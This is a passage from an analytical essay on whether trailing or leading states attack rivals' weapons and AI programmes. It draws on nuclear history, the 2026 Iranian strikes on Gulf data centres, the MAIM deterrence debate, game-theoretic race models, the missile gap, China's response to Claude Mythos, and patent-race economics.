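The United States seriously considered attacking China's first nuclear weapons programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the discussions in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000/01). President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform Asian politics. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Officials also discussed air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

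In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of attacking China's nuclear sites. An attack might delay the bomb by only a few years, and American intelligence could not be sure of finding every site. On 15 September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they had thought was not yet working.

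The would-be attacker here had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when China had none. It faced very little risk of nuclear retaliation from China itself and still decided that the attack was not worth it. Likewise, Washington did not attack the Soviet programme during the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the general in charge of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he said publicly that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

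On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating, and killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Israel was ahead of Iraq, since it had its own undeclared nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to make material for bombs.

Whether the raid worked is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear work was disorganised before the attack and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected and whose other claims have proved unreliable, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States and its allies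 in 1991. But that war and the UN inspections after it ended the secret programme, and its extent surprised the inspectors. The attack seems to have removed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another.

Later attacks have had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, which was again an attack by nuclear-armed states on a state without nuclear weapons.

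Attacks by a side that believed it was behind are much rarer. During the Second World War, British and American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in the race for an atomic bomb. German physicists needed heavy water for a reactor, and in February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the equipment that made it at the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. The plant was working again within months. American aircraft bombed it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing 18 people. The Allies were well ahead by then. They were also already at war with Germany, so attacking the plant did not risk starting a new conflict.

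Japan in 1941 is the clearest case of a trailing state starting a war. Its attack shows how hard it is to stop a rival's growth by destroying what the rival already has. The raid on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged eight American battleships, but six returned to service. American shipyards, thousands of kilometres out of reach, completed more than a dozen large aircraft carriers before the war ended.

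Stalin's case fits this view even less well. He had agents inside the American bomb project, but historians know of no Soviet attempt to sabotage it. While his scientists worked on a copy of the bomb, he kept an army in Eastern Europe that could have overrun America's allies. This resembles the top of the MAIM ladder, where a state threatens something other than the project itself.

Most states that attacked a rival's weapons programme in peacetime were ahead, and their targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. This pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly. The pattern gives little support to the idea that a trailing nuclear power would attack a leading one. The Soviet Union, China and the United States have all had nuclear rivals with growing arsenals, and none of them has bombed those rivals' weapons laboratories.

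### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iran launched swarms of drones at American data centres in the Gulf. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), which carried a Wall Street Journal report, said that an Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

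Amazon confirmed lasting damage on 15 September. Its cloud business said it was "unable to restore access" to data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and has effectively taken the whole region there offline.

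Iran's strikes on American data centres are poor evidence for MAIM, even though Iran is far behind the United States in AI and was attacking the leader's computing infrastructure. Iran was already under attack, and its state broadcaster described the strikes as retaliation (Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026)). The data centres were expensive American property within range. No AI company has said that it was training a leading model at these sites, and American AI progress did not visibly slow in the following months.

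The strikes show that data centres are fragile. Drones, which are cheap compared with the buildings they hit, did damage that one of the world's richest companies could not fully repair in half a year. The strikes may also have slowed new construction. MSN reported that a plan for OpenAI to be the first tenant of a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi appeared to have stalled, because OpenAI had not signed a lease. If investors avoid places within a hostile state's range, threats alone can affect where companies build.

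Distance makes it hard for China to attack American data centres. Most of the important ones are in the American interior, and China built most of the missiles that can reach them to carry nuclear warheads, so Washington might mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Taiwan is much closer, and its factories make nearly all the advanced AI chips that American companies design. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt American AI without an attack on American soil, although it would also risk war with the United States. Delaney notes that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

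### How long a successful attack would last

Even a very destructive attack might not delay the leader for long, because AI companies add computing power so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing power and doubles it every year, so it expects to have 200 in one year and 400 in two. A rival destroys 90 of the 100. If construction continues as planned, the country will reach 200 about six months late and 400 about three and a half months late, because most of the computing power it will own in two years had not yet been built when the attack happened.

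This example favours the defender by ignoring the research lost in the meantime and assuming that chip factories and power stations survive, investors keep paying, and the attacker does not strike again. An attacker who also hit the factories could cause a much longer delay, but would have to hit more targets in more countries, including some not involved in the dispute. The defender could also take over all the surviving chips and give them to its best laboratory, which would leave the leading project better off than the total losses suggest.

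Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a threat of open attack is not credible. He thinks neither rival could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. And if a state reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it could use the system to block the attack.

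His objection is weaker against covert sabotage, which needs no missiles and may not need to reach hundreds of sites. A flaw hidden in widely used software could spoil training runs at several companies, and China could claim to have planted one even if it had not. The owners might then hesitate to trust their models with military work. Judging by Stuxnet, though, the defender usually finds the flaw, repairs the damage and improves its security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

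### Restraint instead of threats

Mazarr also objects to the comparison with mutual assured destruction. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first at any time. Each would watch the other's laboratories with something close to paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that great powers will be tempted to sabotage threatening AI projects in any case, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

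Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He would back the promise with better intelligence about the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. This would mean making data centres harder to find and destroy, and preparing power grids, hospitals and other essential services to work through disruption. He expects AI to advance in many uneven steps rather than one leap, so he thinks neither side will face a single moment when it must strike or submit. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly recommends that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI instead of trying to win the race or restrict it.

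The two camps give opposite advice about data centres. Delaney writes that for MAIM to work, they should be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not be so well protected that rivals cannot see or hack them. Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and defended. This would make an attack less tempting, but a worried rival would find it harder to check what the leader is doing, which works against Mazarr's own wish for better intelligence.

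Mazarr's plan also suits the leader better than the trailing state. Washington can promise not to attack, harden its data centres and invest enough to stay ahead. Beijing, with far fewer chips, may be unable to follow the plan's advice not to fall decisively behind. It would give up the threat of sabotage in return for a promise that the commitment problem gives it reason to doubt. The promise might be more credible if it came with something the leader could not easily take back, such as chips already installed in Chinese data centres.

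## Whether confirming the gap calms or provokes the trailing state

A government can fear a rival's lead in AI for years without knowing how large it is. A shared evaluation measures the lead, so the trailing state no longer has to prepare for the worst gap it can imagine, though the commitment problem remains. Theorists have built two models of how the trailing state then responds, which share most of their assumptions but reach different conclusions.

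### Why more information can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, and most later work on AI races starts from it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

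Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, and the winner of a safe race gets 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds a rival's safe win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety level S, the trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level below S − D, so its best expected payoff from winning is about S − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × S. The trailing team therefore does better by cutting corners when S − D is greater than (1 − e) × S, which simplifies to S greater than D/e.

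The leader can work this out too, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as e. If it chose more than D/e, the trailing team would overtake it. It has no reason to choose less, because it already wins at D/e.

If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. That would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win, which is worth half of 0.4. If the enmity is 1, the leader can keep its safety at only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The trailing team loses the race in both cases, but its willingness to gamble forces the leader to lower its safety.

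Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability but not their rival's, and for teams that know neither. A team may not know its own capability if, for example, it is a laboratory that can't tell how hard the last steps to very powerful AI will be. The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give for two teams whose capabilities are each drawn at random between zero and a maximum.

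| | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know neither capability take full precautions in both rows, because each is as likely to be ahead as behind and would gain too little by taking risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones become reckless. In the lower row, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, even if its rival is weaker. When teams know both capabilities, closely matched teams become reckless, however strong they are.

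Which kind of recklessness is more common depends on the numbers. In the upper row, capability varies a lot, so two teams are fairly often close but seldom both weak. When each team knows only its own strength, a disaster requires both to be weak. In the lower row, weak teams are common, and many of them calm down when they learn that the race is not close. The abstract's unqualified claim that more information means more danger is therefore too simple for the paper's own results. Open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill counts for little, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of the formulas.

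### When luck decides part of the race

In that model the higher score always wins. Trager, working with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, changed this assumption so that a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 60 percent of the time if decisiveness is 2, about 77 percent if it is 6, and about 98 percent if it is 20.

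If two evenly matched states both take full precautions, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, each has an even chance of a safe win and a payoff of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.8 while decisiveness is 2, it wins 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of those wins are safe, so its payoff falls to 0.48. If decisiveness is 20, the same cut raises its payoff to about 0.79. Its rival then has to cut safety too, which starts a race to the bottom.

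When decisiveness is low, two states that learn they are close need not panic. Revealing capabilities still calms weak states that would otherwise take risks without knowing their rival's capabilities. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, revealing both states' capabilities lowers the risk of disaster when decisiveness is below 6 and raises it when decisiveness is higher. Jensen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this model, similarly conclude that public information reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

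The disagreement therefore depends on how decisive a small lead in AI is. Trager and his co-authors expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. AI companies now release new models every few weeks, each building on the last, which suggests that a small lead in skill or speed will usually decide the outcome. If so, confirming a narrow gap is dangerous. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 suggests that decisiveness is low, because a company with fewer chips came close to the leaders partly through better ideas.

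In both models, a state chooses only how much to skimp on safety. It can't double its budget, steal the leader's weights or sabotage a data centre. So the models are evidence about how reckless a state would be with its own systems, and about little else. A government that became more careful with its own systems after a joint test might also send more spies.

Both models also assume that states believe what they learn. In one historical case, a state believed it was far behind its rival when it was actually ahead, and the rival was later publicly revealed to be the one behind.

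### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American leaders thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit American cities from Soviet soil. Trager and his co-authors note that by 1957 the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959. After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled asking him how he could say this when the country had only two or three missiles, and being told that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

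Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hoped that a United States that thought itself behind would give way in disputes such as the one over Berlin, but it built missiles instead. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on closing the "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not publish his evidence without revealing how American spy planes had collected it.

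In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of film that a Corona spy satellite had dropped from orbit. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights before it. Further missions in the summer of 1961 covered most of the places where analysts had expected to find missile bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was meanwhile telling British and American officers that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September the American agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was four, and the United States had about 40 missiles.

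Trager and his co-authors use this case to support their model. They argue that the United States raced because it privately believed it was weak, and that it might not have raced if the Soviet Union had been able to prove its claims. They contrast the American case with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons but did not set off a race because its rivals did not know they were behind.

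Their account explains the start of the American build-up better than its size. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, and most entered service after it knew that the gap was false. By then the programme had contracts, factories and supporters in Congress. The Air Force wanted several thousand missiles, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reportedly thought that 1,000 was the fewest he could defend politically. The news that the gap was false came too late to calm the Americans. Proof of a real Soviet lead also seems unlikely to have persuaded them to give up, given what they spent after Sputnik.

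### Telling Moscow that it was behind

Khrushchev renewed his threats over Berlin in June 1961, and in August East Germany began building the Wall. Kennedy's advisers decided to let Khrushchev know that they knew he was bluffing about Soviet nuclear strength. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the Iron Curtain was not so solid that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value. He listed hundreds of long-range bombers, dozens of ICBMs and six submarines carrying 96 missiles. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first".

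He gave no Soviet figures and did not mention satellites. Roger Hilsman, who ran intelligence at the State Department, later wrote that officials also briefed American allies, including some whose governments they knew had Soviet spies in them, so that the spies would confirm the message.

Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had, but they learned that Washington and everyone else knew too. A shared evaluation of AI would both tell the trailing state where it stood and end any advantage the state had gained from keeping others unsure.

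Two days after the speech, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress in Moscow that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. On 30 October a Soviet bomber dropped the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Khrushchev had decided that summer to resume nuclear testing and had announced this test on 17 October, four days before the speech, so it was not planned as a response to Gilpatric. The bomb was also far too heavy for any Soviet missile, so it did little to close the real gap.

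Khrushchev took his most dangerous step in May 1962, when he persuaded his colleagues to send nuclear missiles secretly to Cuba. The Soviet Union then had at most a few dozen ICBMs, but it had hundreds of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. Installing the planned 40 launchers in Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that Washington already knew the Soviets had such missiles and was surprised only that Moscow had dared to send them to Cuba. After American aircraft photographed the sites in October, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

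Historians disagree about why Khrushchev risked putting missiles in Cuba. In his memoirs he said he mainly wanted to protect the island, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, though he added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, who worked in Soviet archives, largely accept that he wanted to protect Cuba and think he was sincerely committed to its revolution. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, writing soon after the crisis, thought he wanted a quick and cheap substitute for the ICBMs he had pretended to have. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali emphasized Cuba in a 1997 book, but gave more importance to the balance of power and Berlin in a 2006 book. William Taubman, Khrushchev's biographer, thinks he saw the missiles as a way to solve several problems at once.

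The choice of weapons supports the balance-of-power explanation. Soviet troops with short-range nuclear weapons would probably have been enough to deter an invasion of Cuba, but the plan also included missiles that could reach most of the United States. The fear of an invasion was real too, though, and nobody can say whether Khrushchev would have sent the missiles if Gilpatric had not given his speech.

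The build-up that followed is easier to connect to the gap. In April 1962 and March 1963 the Soviet government approved the two ICBMs that later made up most of its force. After the Cuban missile crisis a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Khrushchev lost power in 1964, and his successors gave the armed forces more money than he had wanted to. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

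On balance, exposure seems to have provoked the Soviet Union. But the evidence has a large flaw: the United States was building hundreds of missiles throughout, and the Soviet Union would have had to respond to those even without the speech. Khrushchev had also suspended a large cut in his army and raised military spending in July 1961, before Washington was sure that the gap was false. By exposing his bluff, the speech took away his cheap alternative to a real build-up. A joint test would do less harm to a government that had never bluffed, and keeping the results confidential would reduce the loss of face.

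### The dangers of suspicion

Leaving the gap uncertain is also dangerous. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled a state that can invest in weapons that would change the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the state never tries, because the rival would attack, and there is peace. If the investment is hidden, the state may be tempted to finish the weapons before its rival can react. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the state is building nothing.

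Langan Riekhof and Lin apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The year before, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Iraq had hidden such programmes before. After the invasion, American troops found no evidence that the programmes had continued.

In AI, the hidden investment might be an unreleased model or a secret training run. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to hold back. But Debs and Monteiro's argument supports shared evaluation only up to a point. In their model, openness keeps the peace because the watching state can credibly threaten war, as the United States could against Iraq. A trailing state that cannot threaten the leader would watch the lead grow, and test results would not restrain anyone.

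Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether clarity or speed matters more. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at one another's abilities, intentions and limits. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's system is for defence or attack will assume the worst. She therefore favours a faster race, provided that governments can see enough of it through published evaluations and visible signs of how much computing power each side uses, without access to the models themselves. She also hopes that rivals could use advanced AI to simulate crises and agree on the likely consequences of their actions.

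Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The Cuban crisis supports her point less well than the others do, because it came a year after satellites had settled who was ahead in missiles. Both sides understood the balance but misjudged what the other would dare to do, and no test of missiles or AI models could have revealed that.

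Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because competition already makes companies test their models more hastily. His objection resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for close rivals. Kreps also recognises that openness is hard to start, since a state may lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own. The joint test avoids some of this problem, because both sides see the results at the same time.

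### China after Claude Mythos

The nearest recent equivalent to a rival's demonstration came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It had found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media program, that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. Anthropic gave access only to about a dozen organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems first.

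Chinese commentators mostly believed the claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates reactions from the following days, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". One security researcher joked that if it was all true, half the people in the field should jump into a river. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC wrote that Chinese security companies could not use the model or see the flaws it found, although Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies ran much of the same software. They expected the gap to widen and to be hard to close soon. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", after the Chinese model that had shocked Americans the year before.

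The Chinese government's reaction is known mainly from anonymous sources. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible weapon and resented being shut out. The Next Web's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that they were drafting sanctions on American AI companies, to be used only if Washington acted first. The sanctions would have done little harm, since Anthropic does no business in China. The same officials wanted a friendly tone in the AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington.

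Chinese officials and state media said less in public about being behind. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) responded to Anthropic's call for tougher American policy by describing the Americans as the worried side. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, went furthest when he warned in September about American models, including Mythos. However, Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The first of the six risks Chen listed was that people would use AI to spread rumours and stir up political opposition.

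Chinese companies tried to catch up. In late June, the security company 360 launched a model that it presented as an alternative to Mythos, according to Constantin's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (2026). Washington had by then barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the ban lasted until July. Also in June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, DW reported. By August, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was reportedly developing a competitor to Mythos, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

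It is hard to say how much Mythos contributed to this. All these companies were competing with American laboratories before April, and a security company has commercial reasons to compare its product with the most famous one. The reports do not describe any programme that Beijing started because of Mythos, although one could exist without foreign journalists knowing.

Beijing also did not clearly relax its rules to help its companies, as the racing models might suggest it would. There is a precedent for relaxing them. Regulators published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were. The draft required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, but the final rules in July asked companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era*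 (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles that depend partly on how capable China's leaders think the country is.

In July 2026 the Chinese government was considering restricting access to the country's best models and using national security law against people who stole or leaked them. Officials discussed these measures with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. The proposals may reflect growing confidence that China's models are worth stealing, or they may simply copy Washington's approach.

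Some of the people building Chinese models describe the pressure to race more openly than officials do. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his skills within a year and regretted it, but wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

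In April, the Chinese technology outlet Founder Park argued instead that if American companies stop releasing their best models, laboratories that are behind will be unable to copy them or even find out how they solve problems. Mythos would then have been an unusually clear look at the gap, and China would go back to guessing how far behind it is. In both of the racing models, a state is most tempted to gamble when it knows only its own weakness.

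## How the size of the gap changes the choice

A government that trusts the results of a joint test knows roughly how many months it is behind. If the gap is three months, it can hope to take the lead with its next model, but if the gap is three years it cannot, and it may decide the money is better spent elsewhere.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly by modelling companies that race for a patent. Their models differ on whether a competitor that is far behind keeps trying.

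### Why a laggard might give up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each finish a number of research steps. In each period a firm can quit, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It knows how far its rival had got by the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has done more research, or to either with equal chance if they have done the same amount.

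Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps at once cost 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the follower hurries and the leader doesn't, they tie, and the follower has an even chance of winning the patent at a cost of 20. But the leader can prevent a tie by hurrying too, so each firm has to be unpredictable. With these numbers, the leader hurries 60 percent of the time and the follower quits 76 percent of the time. On average, the follower gains nothing by staying in.

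If the leader has two steps left and the follower has four, the follower does better to quit at once. If it hurries and the leader takes one step, it is still one step behind. That position is worth nothing on average, and hurrying has lowered its payoff by 20. The same reasoning applies to every larger gap.

If the patent's value rises to 1,000, the leader hurries 96 percent of the time when the follower is one step behind, and the follower's average gain is still zero. A follower two steps behind therefore still quits. By this logic, high stakes alone would not keep a state in the race when it is far behind.

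The follower stays in only if it has some hope of taking the lead, which the four economists call leapfrogging. It may hope for luck. If research has two stages, a firm that trails in the first may still make the first-stage discovery before its rival and suddenly become the favourite. Secrecy can also give it hope, because it may catch up before the leader notices. When firms can observe each other twice as often, the follower quits at half the gap. If they could observe each other instantly, the follower would quit at the smallest gap, provided that the race cannot be profitable for both firms. If states behaved like these firms, regular joint tests would discourage a trailing state in the same way.

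In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both gradually try harder as the gap narrows. In their earlier paper, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner also depends on factors such as how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. So a laggard that wants the prize more than the leader does may still win. Some other models reverse the usual result, so that the follower tries harder and the lead keeps changing hands.

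### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. They studied 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994 and measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. The horizontal axis shows how hard firms compete, not how far apart they are, although this well-known curve is easy to misread as a relation between effort and the size of the gap.

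The effect of competition on innovation depends on the gap between firms. Suppose the leader in an industry earns 100 and the laggard earns nothing. Two level firms earn 50 each if they avoid a price war and nothing if they fight one. Where price wars are usual, a level firm gains 100 by getting ahead instead of 50, so it innovates more, while a laggard gains nothing by catching up instead of 50, so it innovates less. As competition increases, industries spend more time with one firm ahead, and the drop in innovation by laggards eventually outweighs the increase by level firms.

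Parity is probably worth more to a state than to a firm in a price war. A country whose AI is as good as its rival's earns no monopoly profit from that AI, but the country is hard to coerce. A trailing state that mainly wants security therefore has a stronger reason to catch up than the laggards in this model.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the explanation on pairs of students in Zurich. The leader of each pair got 200 points a round, and players who were level got either 100 points each or nothing. When level players got nothing, they invested 35 percent more in long games and 28 percent more in short ones. Players who were behind invested less in that case, especially in short games, where they had little time to overtake the leader after drawing level. Askenazy, Cahn and Irac found results consistent with the theory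 among large French firms.

The experiment is good evidence that laggards are discouraged when they expect to gain nothing from drawing level, but it is weak evidence about states that are far behind, because the laggards in this part of the study started only one step back.

### Why a follower might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the opposite result about the follower. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

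In the outcome called pacing, the follower always develops at top speed. The leader may race for a while, but then it pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower has no reason to hold back, because its profits rise with every improvement and only the most advanced AI creates danger. But the leader raises the risk of losing everything if it goes further ahead.

When the risk is low, both firms race, and when it is high, the leader does better to slow down. In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than one that never slows. The leader gains from slowing down only if the rival will also slow down after catching up.

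The follower's persistence depends on the assumption that development has no direct cost. In the same example, a firm one unit behind earns about 14 percent of what it would earn if it were level, and a firm two units behind earns about 2 percent, where one unit is the capability a firm gains in one unit of time at top speed. A small improvement raises a firm's profit by the same proportion at any gap, so a firm far behind gains very little money from it, but the gain is still worth having if the improvement is free.

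If developing AI instead cost a fixed amount per month, the follower would quit once the gap was wide enough for the cost to exceed the gain, as it does in the patent race. It could still race for the profits it would earn after catching up, but a wider gap delays those profits. Fudenberg and Koh do not include such a cost, so this is an inference from their profit formula.

A trailing state will probably go on developing AI however large the gap, though it may give up trying to take the lead. Frontier AI is extremely expensive, which favours the patent-race model, but the loser of a patent race gets nothing, while the maker of the second-best AI can still sell it, and a government can still use it in hospitals and weapons.

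Secrecy helps the follower in the patent race, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it gives either firm a reason to race. Suppose a firm doing safety research advances at half of top speed, and each firm sees its rival's progress six months late. A firm that secretly speeds up will gain a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which firms that stop can never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly in that model, both firms may race until disaster. Faster news therefore makes the follower more willing to quit in the patent race and the leader more willing to pause in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

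### An example with all four responses

Firms in these models cannot steal from or sabotage their rivals. The following example adds both options, using invented numbers only to show how the gap and the stakes could together affect the choice.

Let S be the loss a state would suffer by staying behind, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst loss it can imagine). Accepting second place is the baseline, worth 0. Every other response is worth its chance of preventing the loss, multiplied by S, minus its cost.

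| Response | Cost | Chance of success at a small gap | Chance of success at a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Theft | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
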